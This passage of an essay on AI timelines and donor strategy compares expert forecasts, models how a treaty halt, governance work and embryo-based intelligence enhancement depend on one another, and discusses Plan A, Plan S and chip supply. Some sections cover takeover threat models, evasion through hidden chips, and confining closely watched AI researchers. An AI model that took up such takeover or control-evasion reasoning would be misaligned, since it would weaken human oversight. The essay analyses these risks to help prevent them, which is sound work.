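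METR's estimate is an uncertain basis for such precise dates. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

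Other forecasters drew similar conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028.

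Until recently, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. Ord had argued that AI is starting to automate proof but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without those abilities. He also thinks AI research needs them less, because a company mainly wants to know which methods work and cares little about theory for its own sake.

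This is probably the most important disagreement about timelines. If better AI comes mostly from trying many small changes and keeping the successful ones, today's systems can already do much of that work. If it also needs rare new ideas, automation may speed up the easy part and then stall. Ord considers both possible. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which supports Patel's view in the short run but doesn't settle what happens after that year.

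### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five. In the July interview, he said he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is often cited as someone with long timelines, but he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He had earlier given 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

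The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 2047.

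This definition makes the panel's dates later than the deadline, perhaps by years. A company might keep a dangerous system for its own use, and a system that costs ten times as much as a human worker might still be able to take over. The institute also finished its survey in May, before the METR report. On one measure, AI was already progressing faster than the panel expected. The median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, but one model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

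That error was typical. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and leaders of AI companies slightly faster. A donor should therefore assume earlier dates than the panel's, but these results can't show how much earlier, because few of them bear on whether AI progress will stall in the 2030s.

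### The chance that time remains

The table gives the chance that each forecaster's event has not happened by the end of 2031, 2036 and 2051 (5, 10 and 25 years from now). Most cells are estimates that fill the gaps between published figures.

| Forecaster and event | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026: top-expert AI | about 45% | 24% | 10% |
| Kokotajlo, adjusted for November 2026 | at most 31% | at most 17% | at most 7% |
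| Erdil, November 2026: full automation | about 70% | about 60% | under 50% |
| Ord, 2026: AI able to take over | about 80% | about 55% | about 33% |
| Median expert on the panel, spring 2026: general AI on the market | over 90% | about 85% | almost 60% |

Kokotajlo's second row needs some explanation. In early 2026 he gave a 72% chance that top-expert AI would arrive after January 2029. By November he gave the equivalent event less than a 50% chance of coming that late. If every later date lost the same proportion of its probability, his 24% would fall to 17% and his 10% to 7%. The real figures could be lower, because evidence of rapid progress may reduce the probability of the most distant dates the most.

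A halt and most governance work have a reasonable chance of having enough time under several of these forecasts, but reprogenetics has a reasonable chance under few of them. With Ord's figures, the chance is about 65% for an eight-year halt and about 33% for reprogenetics. With Kokotajlo's adjusted figures, those chances fall to about 20% and at most 7%. An emergency halt that took fifteen months would have about a 50% chance even under the AI Futures Project's November forecast.

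The 25-year column also overstates the chance that reprogenetics will have enough time, because 25 years only covers the children growing up. Benson-Tilsen's model adds an average of 20 years for them to solve alignment, which makes 45 in total. The chance of having 45 years is about one in five with Ord's figures and just over one in three with the panel's.

The bets depend on having enough time, but some need more than others. Under Ord's forecast, only about half of the futures with enough time for the eight-year halt also have enough for reprogenetics. Under Kokotajlo's, about a third do.

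### Forecasts that leave out a slowdown

Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November update assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano's one-in-three figure depends on a similar assumption. Actual development could be slower, because governments might intervene or companies might hold back. The panel's experts, by contrast, had to say when general AI would be on the market, so they could allow for regulation or a war over Taiwan. Some of the gap between Kokotajlo's row and theirs may come from this difference in assumptions rather than from disagreement about the technology.

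A forecast that assumes no slowdown is the right one for judging whether there is enough time to achieve a halt. A forecast that included the chance of a halt would count the time gained from a halt as time available to achieve one. A donor considering reprogenetics would want a forecast that includes possible slowdowns, since the children would benefit from any delay, whoever caused it.

### Early medians and long tails

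Someone who gives dangerous AI an even chance of arriving within two years still has reason to think about 2051. If the hazard rate stayed constant, with an even chance every two years, the probability that dangerous AI still hadn't arrived after 25 years would be about 1 in 6,000. But the rate doesn't have to stay constant, so Kokotajlo can reasonably give that outcome a probability hundreds of times higher.

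Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that current methods lead quickly to dangerous AI, with a hazard rate of 40% a year. The other 20% is for the possibility that researchers still lack some essential idea, in which case the hazard rate is 2%. The chance that the deadline has not come after t years is

0.8 × 0.6ᵗ + 0.2 × 0.98ᵗ.

The median time until dangerous AI is just under two years, but there is a 12% chance of reaching year 25 without it. Nearly all of that 12% comes from the second term. The overall hazard rate starts at 32% a year and falls to about 3% after ten years without dangerous AI, because such a long delay would be strong evidence that something was missing.

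Ord gives two reasons for keeping a distribution this broad. First, well-informed people disagree about timelines, and anyone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Second, many of those people have broad distributions themselves. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the *AI 2027* team did not think they could confidently predict a specific year even when they published it.

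Forecasts of when the automated coder will arrive can move by a year or more in a single quarter. In the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Then METR reported an acceleration that was very unlikely under Kokotajlo's model. The forecasts could move back if, say, METR's estimate proved too high.

For reprogenetics, the probability of the slow scenario matters much more than the median. If the hazard rate under current methods were 25% instead of 40%, the median in the example would rise from two years to a little over three, but the chance of reaching year 25 would still be 12%. If the forecaster instead lowered the chance of a missing idea from 20% to 5%, the median would hardly change, but the chance of reaching year 25 would fall to 3%.

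## Does a halt buy the time that the other bets need?

A laboratory or a policy institute has to finish its work before dangerous AI arrives, and a halt delays that arrival. A long enough halt could turn a short timeline into a long one for the other bets in the donor's fund. But a halt doesn't make AI safe, so someone still has to put the extra time to use.

### Bets in series and in parallel

Engineers say parts are *in parallel* when any one of them is enough, like spare pumps on a ship, and *in series* when all of them have to work, like the links of a chain. The arithmetic for the donor has so far treated the bets as parallel, with one success enough to avert disaster. For a halt and enhancement, that is right only in some futures. In the table, "short" and "long" describe how much time enhancement would have without a halt.

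| | No halt | A long enough halt |
|---|---|---|
| Short future | Enhancement fails too | Enhancement is one possible way out of the halt |
| Long future | Enhancement can still succeed, so it backs up the failed halt | Enhancement has time to spare |

If dangerous AI is close, enhancement can help only if the treaty campaign succeeds. If the campaign fails, dangerous AI arrives while the enhanced children are still at school. If it succeeds, the children have time to grow up, but they still have to solve alignment. Enhancement can make up for a failed halt only if dangerous AI is a long way off.

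Suppose, as before, that there is a 40% chance of a long future and that enhancement works half the time if it has long enough. Give the halt a 20% chance in either kind of future. If a halt were a success in itself, at least one of the two bets would succeed 36% of the time. If a halt only buys time, and enhancement is the only way to use it, the chance of success is

0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 26%.

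Enhancement alone would succeed 20% of the time, so the halt adds six points instead of sixteen.

Timelines determine which arrangement matters more. With Ord's one-in-three chance of having 25 years, about 29% of enhancement's chance of success comes from futures in which AI would have arrived too soon without a halt. With Kokotajlo's 7% chance, the share is about 73%. A donor who expects AI soon and funds reprogenetics anyway is therefore mostly betting that a treaty will delay AI.

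### How long would the halt have to last?

Benson-Tilsen's 2022 model of enhancement assumes that the children need 20 years to grow up and then an average of 20 more to solve alignment. It doesn't include a halt, but one is easy to add. Suppose a halt starts now and removes the hazard completely for H years, after which the hazard rate returns to h. If the halt ends before the children have grown up, the chance of finishing in time is the chance without a halt divided by (1 − h)^H, because those H years no longer carry any risk. A longer halt also protects some of the research, which makes the calculation slightly longer. The figures in the table are new calculations, not Benson-Tilsen's, and assume that the enhancement method arrives in five years.

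| Length of halt | 5% hazard afterwards | 10% hazard afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| 10 years | 17.4% | 3.0% |
| 25 years | 37.7% | 14.8% |
| 40 years | 78% | 64% |
| 50 years | 96% | 93% |

At a 5% hazard rate, the first ten years of a halt add seven percentage points, while extending it from 25 to 40 years adds about 40. When a ten-year halt ends, the oldest children are about four, and they face 15 dangerous years before they can start work. A 40-year halt covers their childhood and most of their research.

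A 25-year halt raises the chance of success most, in proportion, for a donor who expects AI soon. It makes success nearly four times as likely at a 5% hazard rate and 14 times as likely at 10%, though the chance at 10% is still only about one in seven.

Starting the halt later makes little difference if the hazard is constant, because every year is then equally dangerous and the halt still removes ten of them. A ten-year halt that begins in year 8 gives the same 17.4%, which includes the chance that AI arrives before the halt does. Under forecasts that put most of the danger in the next few years, a late halt would remove much less of it than an early one.

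### A longer halt or faster enhancement?

Benson-Tilsen borrows the word "out" from card players, who use it for a card that could still win them the game. He argues in the *FAQ* that if humanity has a single long-term out, bringing it forward by a year is worth exactly as much as extending a pause by a year.

In the model, a perfect halt gives the other bets more time. Only the number of dangerous years between the end of the halt and the end of the research matters. With a ten-year halt and a 5% hazard afterwards, either getting the method a year sooner or extending the halt by a year raises the chance of success from 17.4% to 18.4%. Once the halt is certain to outlast the research, neither change raises the chance any further.

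If some dangerous research continues during the halt, an extra year of halt no longer helps as much as getting the method a year sooner. Suppose the hazard is 2% a year during the halt and 5% a year afterwards. A ten-year halt then gives a 14.3% chance of success. An extra year of halt raises this to 14.7%, because it replaces a year at 5% with a year at 2%. Getting the method a year sooner raises it to 15.0%, because it removes a year at 5%.

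The chance that nobody achieves a halt at all makes a bigger difference. If a perfect ten-year halt has a 20% chance of happening, adding an eleventh year to the treaty raises the overall chance of success by only about 0.2 percentage points. A year's progress on enhancement in the laboratory raises it by about 0.6 points, because faster enhancement helps with or without a treaty. But campaigners can also try to make a halt more likely. Raising the chance of a ten-year halt from 20% to 30% adds 0.7 points to the overall chance of success, and the same increase for a 25-year halt adds 2.7.

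All this assumes that enhancement is the only way to use the time a halt provides. Any other use, such as ordinary alignment research, makes a year of halt more valuable but doesn't add to the value of a year of faster embryology. Benson-Tilsen's equality is a good argument against neglecting enhancement during a halt, but a poor guide to dividing money between enhancement and a halt.

### Plan A and Plan S

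The best-known plan for a slowdown would delay superintelligence by about ten years. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (2026), the American and Chinese governments push it back from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't predict it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the group gives something like it a 5–20% chance.

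Plan A is a controlled slowdown with a pause in the middle. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect, then let companies train more capable systems, up to a limit that rises at the same pace in both countries. In the mid-2030s they pause development, with AI about as capable as the best human experts. They confine these systems to secure data centres and have them work on alignment.

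Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly:

- Agreements fall apart. The New START treaty on nuclear arms expired in 2026, after Russia had suspended its part in it, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.
- A government might hide about 1.5% of its chips, which could give it a decisive lead after somewhat more than a decade.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so that one day a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous system.
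- The world also runs other risks while it waits, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe AI could reduce.

His examples of failed agreements are selective. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, longer than the 45 years that Benson-Tilsen's plan takes on average. North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons, and the rest of the world survived, but one defection of that kind might end a halt.

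Plan S is the scenario's version of a full shutdown. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises it as a world where governments ban research into better algorithms, AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower than before. The scenario allows that Plan S might be better than Plan A, but still favours Plan A because even a well-run shutdown would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race.

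Others hope for much more time. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone from Lightcone, whose staff worked on the scenario, agreed that a version of Plan S lasting more than 25 years would be preferable. The commenter also liked a "Plan A*", in which governments restrict the supply of chips but let algorithmic research continue, and guessed that this alone could provide 15 to 30 years. Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty to postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades".

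| Proposal | Time gained | Slow governance work | Reprogenetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | About 10 years, longer if alignment proves hard | Most of it fits | Too slow; the oldest children are about eight in 2040 |
| Plan A* | 15–30 years | Fits | The children grow up only near the upper end |
| Plan S, if it collapses as its authors expect | About 10 years | Most of it fits | Too slow |
| Plan S, as supporters hope | More than 25 years | Fits | The children grow up, but may need another 20 years for the research |

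Ten years is enough to pass laws, build a research field and move some junior officials into senior posts. It might be enough for adult enhancement if somebody finds a method. But if reprogenetics is ready in five years, the first children will only be in primary school when Plan A ends. Expert AI might finish the biology three years sooner, in which case the children would be eleven when Plan A ends.

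To end the pause, Plan A relies on AI to do the research that Benson-Tilsen wants enhanced people to do. But it also lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so enhanced people could become useful if the AIs failed and the agreement held until the 2050s or later.

How much Plan S would help enhancement depends on how long governments would keep it up. If it cut the hazard from 5% to 0.5% and lasted 25 years, enhancement would have about a 33% chance of success, compared with about 17% if the plan collapsed after ten years.

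A halt can help even if nobody knows in advance how long it will last. If it has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it lasts nine and a half years on average. Enhancement then has about a 19% chance of success, slightly better than with a halt certain to last ten years, because the occasional very long halt helps so much. A donor can reasonably support a fragile halt, but shouldn't count on it for reprogenetics, because at that rate of collapse it has only a 7% chance of lasting 25 years.

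### Better algorithms and spare chips

Limits on chips do not stop a researcher who finds a way to train dangerous AI on much less hardware. One commenter on the scenario thought that researchers would probably discover and publish such a method if they kept sharing ideas freely. The commenter wanted governments to restrict publication, require security clearances and, ideally, make it illegal to pay anyone to do AI research.

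Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to secrecy and would require companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their systems. Kokotajlo and his co-authors argue that publication weakens the motive to look for better algorithms, since competitors could copy them at once, and lets outsiders check for dangerous practices. They want most progress to come from more chips, which governments can count and, if necessary, destroy. Another commenter pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments alone had an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing.

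The secrecy proposal could slow discovery, but that reply exposes a serious flaw in the proposal. Publication is also flawed, because a dangerous method can't be withdrawn once it is public. Scher and colleagues' restrictions on certain kinds of research fall between secrecy and publication. Some limit on research seems unavoidable if a halt has to last decades, and Benson-Tilsen himself doubts that a ban could stop all work towards AGI.

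Suppose a halt lasts 25 years, but the hazard rises steadily from zero at the start to its old level of 5% at the end, as better algorithms weaken the limits on chips. In the model, enhancement's chance of success is then about 20%, the same as with a perfect halt of twelve and a half years.

A halt could also make the years after it more dangerous. If companies keep making chips while nobody may train larger systems, and the halt then collapses, the race would restart with far more computing power than before. Forecasters call this unused capacity an *overhang*. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a broken deal could leave companies with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, which is why Plan A would have governments destroy the data centres built since the agreement.

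The damage depends on how long the extra danger lasts. If a ten-year halt ends in one burst of danger and the hazard then returns to 5%, the halt has still helped enhancement unless the burst has more than a 40% chance of ending in disaster, which is the risk the ten quiet years removed. If the hazard instead doubles to 10% and stays there, a ten-year halt cuts enhancement's chance of success from 10.4% to 3.0%, and the halt would have to last almost 22 years to break even. A permanent doubling is a pessimistic assumption, but it shows why a treaty should cover the manufacture of chips as well as their use.

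One commenter would go further and dismantle the chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the agreement then broke down, the commenter estimated, companies would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. This would suit reprogenetics, because the children would have time to grow up even if the treaty failed. Kokotajlo thought the idea might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter far more if the world had given up its other chips. The commenter replied that chips tend to fail after about five years and that spies would probably find the project.

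### "Pause for what?"

A common objection to a halt is that its supporters can't say how they would use the time. If nobody knows how to solve alignment now, then after ten more years people might have better chips and still not know how to solve it.

Benson-Tilsen takes the objection seriously and proposes enhancement as the answer. He compares a pause without progress towards a way out to bailing water from a leaking boat without patching the hull. He also thinks work on enhancement should start before the pause does, and the model's results support this. With a perfect 25-year halt, the chance of success is 37.7% if the method arrives in year 5, but 22.5% if a lack of early funding delays it to year 15. He adds that enhanced people wouldn't necessarily have to solve alignment, since they might find ways to keep a stricter ban in force and so gain more time.

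Kokotajlo would instead use the time to have AIs do the research. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a decade probably wouldn't be enough for humans alone, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could finish in a few years. That would be much quicker than raising children, but people would have to trust the AI before they had solved alignment, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhancement. Under Plan A, the AIs would be confined and closely watched to try to get around this problem, but Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

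When a reader asked him why Plan S left out enhancement, he answered that it was only one of several ways the world could become better prepared. Others included lie detectors, better public reasoning, and a rule that developers must prove their systems safe. He also feared that enhanced people might race to build superintelligence faster. The reader replied that the extra time was meant for enhancement, and that making an irreversible decision without it would be like making one while drunk or tired.

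They were partly talking about different things. The reader imagined raising the intelligence of the whole population, which Kokotajlo thought would take at least 40 years and probably more than 60, because most parents would wait to see how the first children turned out. Benson-Tilsen's model only requires enough gifted people to staff a research field, so most parents don't have to take part. His estimate of 20 years from the method to the first researchers is about right for that.

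There is also a case for waiting without any particular plan. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry thought the world might become much more peaceful and democratic over the next century, as Europe has since 1926. If America and China were as friendly in 2126 as France and Germany are now, they could restart AI development far more carefully. That may be true, but Europe's worst war came after 1926, so a much shorter wait could easily end at a bad moment.

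Other people expect the work to be slow. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI criticised plans that would give researchers only a couple of months. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that delay would give society more time to prepare and solve the problems. These are reasons to want more than a few months, but they don't show how many years would be enough. The case for a 25-year halt over a ten-year one is much stronger if somebody is already working on a 25-year project.

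### Nick Bostrom's case for a short delay

A halt would also delay a safe superintelligence, which might cure most of what kills about 170,000 people every day. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with a safe one. On those figures, launching it today is better than never launching it as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

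If research is making superintelligence safer, it may pay to wait. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the present death rate, 1 in 40 per year, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

In the formula, another year of research cuts the risk a little further, but some people who would have lived to benefit die during that year. Bostrom would launch once the loss from those deaths exceeds the gain from the lower risk.

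If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, the formula gives a wait of about 21 years. The chance that AI would kill everyone would then still be 32%. With the same rate of progress, an initial risk of 50% justifies waiting about nine years, and an initial risk of 20% justifies no wait at all. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest, and long only when the risk starts very high and research reduces it slowly but appreciably.

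Twenty-one years would be enough for nearly all slow governance work, but the enhanced children would be about fifteen. Bostrom's formula also assumes that safety research advances at a constant rate, whereas the point of enhancement is that progress might be slow for decades and then speed up. His method can handle that case as well. Suppose ordinary research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, but enhanced researchers would remove it entirely in year 45. Without them, the best date to launch is year 31, which gives people now alive an average of about 218 more years of life. Waiting until year 45 gives about 480, even though two-thirds of those people would have died by then. If the enhanced researchers have only an even chance of success, the average is still about 344. (These are new calculations on Bostrom's assumptions.)

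If ordinary progress is 5% a year, the shorter wait is better, because launching in year 21 gives about 577 years. So even someone who cares only about people alive today can favour a halt of several decades, but only if they think that today's researchers are making almost no progress and that enhanced ones would do much better, which is roughly what Benson-Tilsen believes.

Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters. He expects safety research to advance fastest once developers have a system they can study directly, so he would move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years. He warns that pausing too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. Even a well-timed pause of two or three years is far too short for reprogenetics.

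His argument changes most for people who also count future generations, a case he leaves for later work. Someone who gives those generations much weight will see extinction as a far greater loss than a few decades' delay. They would want to wait for as long as waiting kept making superintelligence safer, unless other dangers grew faster than the risk from superintelligence fell.

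## What else do the bets share besides the need for time?

Even if dangerous AI is decades away, the three bets could fail together for other reasons. A halt needs two rival governments to cooperate and inspectors to keep track of the world's AI chips, and slow governance work depends partly on the same conditions. Enhancement depends on very few of them, so it offers some protection if politics fails, but none if dangerous AI arrives early. Several of these conditions also become less likely to hold as the years pass, so more time alone doesn't make the bets succeed.

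### Cooperation between the United States and China

Both governments have to agree to a halt and then keep agreeing. A treaty that lasted 25 years would have to survive six American presidential elections. If each election had a 10% chance of producing a president who abandoned the treaty, it would have only a 53% chance of surviving all six.

Governance work needs less cooperation. Congress can pass a safety law without China's agreement, although one of the strongest arguments against doing so is that the US could fall behind China. Verification research, by contrast, is of little use unless both countries want to verify something. Reprogenetics needs almost no cooperation, since a laboratory in one permissive country could do the work.

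The US and China can share AI safety tests while racing each other, but they would have to stop racing to halt development. They plan to share testing methods at their new dialogue on AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that when the two governments announced their channel for AI incidents in September, it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported.

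Cooperation could fail whether the deadline comes early or late. If it comes before 2029, Trump and Xi will probably have to agree, and Trump opposes global rules. Relations after that are very hard to predict. In his essay for Forethought, Ord notes that the past nine years brought the invasion of Ukraine, a pandemic and the growing isolation of the United States, and that the next nine could bring as much change.

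In some futures, dangerous AI might take a long time to arrive because cooperation had already failed. If China invaded Taiwan, the West would lose its main source of advanced chips. China would suffer too, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to disruptions in chip supply at 2.7 times that of the United States. A war could therefore delay dangerous AI by years, which would give reprogenetics more time, but it would also rule out a treaty and so defeat the halt.

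### A concentrated chip supply

Governments could enforce limits on computing today because so few companies make or own AI chips. About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power.

Even so, smugglers have gotten many chips past export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. That would be enough for some 41,000 clusters at the 16-chip limit in MIRI's treaty. A treaty should work better than export controls because inspectors could also search inside China, but they would have many chips to find.

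The supply is also becoming less concentrated. Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). China's leading memory maker, CXMT, took in about $17.8 billion in the third quarter, seven times as much as a year earlier, though Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, attributes part of the increase to higher prices during a shortage. Chinese engineers have built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, the type that prints the most advanced chips. The official target for making working chips with it is 2028, but people close to the project told reporters that 2030 was more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

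China is still far behind in making AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and its manufacturing partner can't buy the best lithography machines. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 but might do so later.

For a halt, though, the number of chips China can make matters more than its gap with Nvidia, because a government that wanted to break the halt would only need enough chips to train a dangerous system. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but Huawei's output would be between half and four-fifths of everything Nvidia will make in 2026.

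The chip supply is most likely to stop being concentrated if AI timelines are long. An emergency halt in 2028 could still rely on that concentration, but a treaty that took eight years and came into force in 2034 might not be able to. By then, better algorithms would also have weakened limits on chips. Ord adds that export controls could backfire by encouraging China to build its own chip industry, which would have had 13 years of practice by 2035.

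Parity could help in one way: American leaders might find a halt easier to accept once they had no lead to give up. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But a halt would be harder to enforce under parity, because inspectors would have to watch two complete supply chains.

Governance work needs chip production to be concentrated only for rules based on computing power, such as a duty to report large training runs. Audits and liability laws don't depend on who makes the chips, and neither does embryology.

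### Is alignment really too hard for today's researchers?

All three bets are worth less if today's researchers can solve alignment in time. Michael Dickens (2026) argues in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* that they are not on course to do so. He criticises AI companies for sidelining pessimists and for relying on early AI systems to do the work. He thinks success would require standards like those of aerospace or cryptography, and that without such changes it would depend on luck.

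If he is wrong, the donor will have wasted money on the three bets, like a homeowner who insures a house that never burns down. The donor doesn't need to hedge against this shared failure, because the world would be safe anyway. But the chance that he is wrong makes the bets less valuable now, especially if ordinary research is more likely to succeed when there is more time.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives several reasons to expect that. Longer timelines would give researchers more years to work and more knowledge from other fields to draw on, and AI would probably improve more slowly once it began to automate its own development. The main counterargument is that current methods may be unusually safe. Today's models learn from human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values. If timelines are long, companies might switch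 to a method without this advantage, such as training a system from scratch to win strategy games.

The effect can be large. The earlier figures were a 40% chance of a long future and, in that case, a seven-in-eight chance that at least one of the three bets succeeds. Suppose ordinary research has a 20% overall chance of solving alignment. If it is equally likely to succeed in short and long futures, there is a 28% chance that the bets avert a disaster that would otherwise have happened. If it can succeed only in long futures, with a 50% chance there, the figure falls to 17.5%, because ordinary research would also succeed in half the futures where the bets do.

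The halt can still be valuable when enhancement isn't. If today's researchers could solve alignment but needed another fifteen years, a fifteen-year halt would give them that time, and enhanced children would be unnecessary. Alignment could also be too hard even for enhanced people. Enhancement would then fail however much time it had, and a halt would protect people only while it lasted.

### Donors who are richest when there is least time

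Many people who want to make AI safer own shares in the companies building it. If powerful AI arrives soon, these shares would probably be worth a fortune, but Forethought doubts that the owners could spend most of it effectively, because new projects take time to start and new researchers take time to train. If powerful AI takes longer to arrive, the shares might crash during an AI slump, or other companies might overtake today's leaders.

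AI shares are a poor way to hold money for slow bets if they lose value in long futures, when those bets have time to use the money. Suppose a donor holds $100 million of AI shares that will triple in value in a short future and halve in a long one. With a 40% chance of a long future, the average outcome is $200 million, but the donor would have only $50 million in the long futures. Selling the shares today and keeping the cash would leave twice as much for those futures. Spending the money on slow bets now would avoid the problem.

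In 2022 Dickens analysed a strategy that would make this mismatch worse. *Mission hedging* means buying investments that do well when the problem a donor cares about gets worse. A donor worried about AI would buy AI shares, to have more money if AI advances quickly and safety work becomes more urgent. Dickens compared moving a philanthropist's money from an existing holding into AI shares with moving it into a diversified portfolio, and assumed that the philanthropist could borrow to invest more in either.

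The answer depends on how much the pace of AI progress varies, how closely share prices follow it, and how much more useful money becomes when AI advances quickly. Dickens found that share prices follow progress only loosely. In data on 66 industries from 1973 to 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns averaged 0.21, and only 0.04 after he subtracted the movement of the whole market. An index of semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, barely higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies. He thought even a carefully designed hedge was unlikely to achieve a correlation above 0.5.

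A diversified portfolio also offers a better return for the same risk. If its expected return is five percentage points higher, AI shares must return five points more than expected to match it, which might not happen even if AI advances quickly. Mission hedging usually did worse in this comparison. Dickens thought it 70% likely that AI safety donors shouldn't put an extra dollar into mission hedging.

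Nvidia's shares rose roughly tenfold between mid-2022 and the end of 2025, so a donor who ignored this advice could have done very well. Dickens had separately considered the case of someone who thinks the market underestimates AI and buys AI shares simply to make a profit. On some of his assumptions, the shares had to beat the market by only one percentage point a year to be the better choice. His weakest assumption was about how the value of money changes with the speed of AI, and he admitted he had little justification for it.

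Dickens mostly assumed that money becomes more useful when AI advances faster, an assumption that matters most to donors who fund slow bets. But he also noted that if rapid progress leaves too little time for the work to succeed, extra money may become less useful, and a donor might want investments that do well when AI is slow. Someone funding reprogenetics is in that position. They have a stronger reason to sell AI shares than the donor Dickens analysed, unless they also plan to fund emergency work if AI advances quickly.

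### Credibility after a long wait

People who warn of disaster in 2028 will find it harder to get others to listen in 2035 if nothing has happened by then. Ord thinks that by that point the public may have dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk from AI, and people working to prevent it may have lost much of their influence. He expected some of this to begin in 2027, because news outlets had reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction.

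So far, events have mostly made the people warning about AI more credible. In *the ai people have been right a lot*, a former sceptic recalls thinking that AI would amount to nothing and that a forecast of AGI by 2047 was absurdly early. The sceptic now thinks the AI safety community was right about the pace of progress, and if anything too cautious. The community is therefore most credible when AI advances quickly, which is also when it has the least time to use that credibility.

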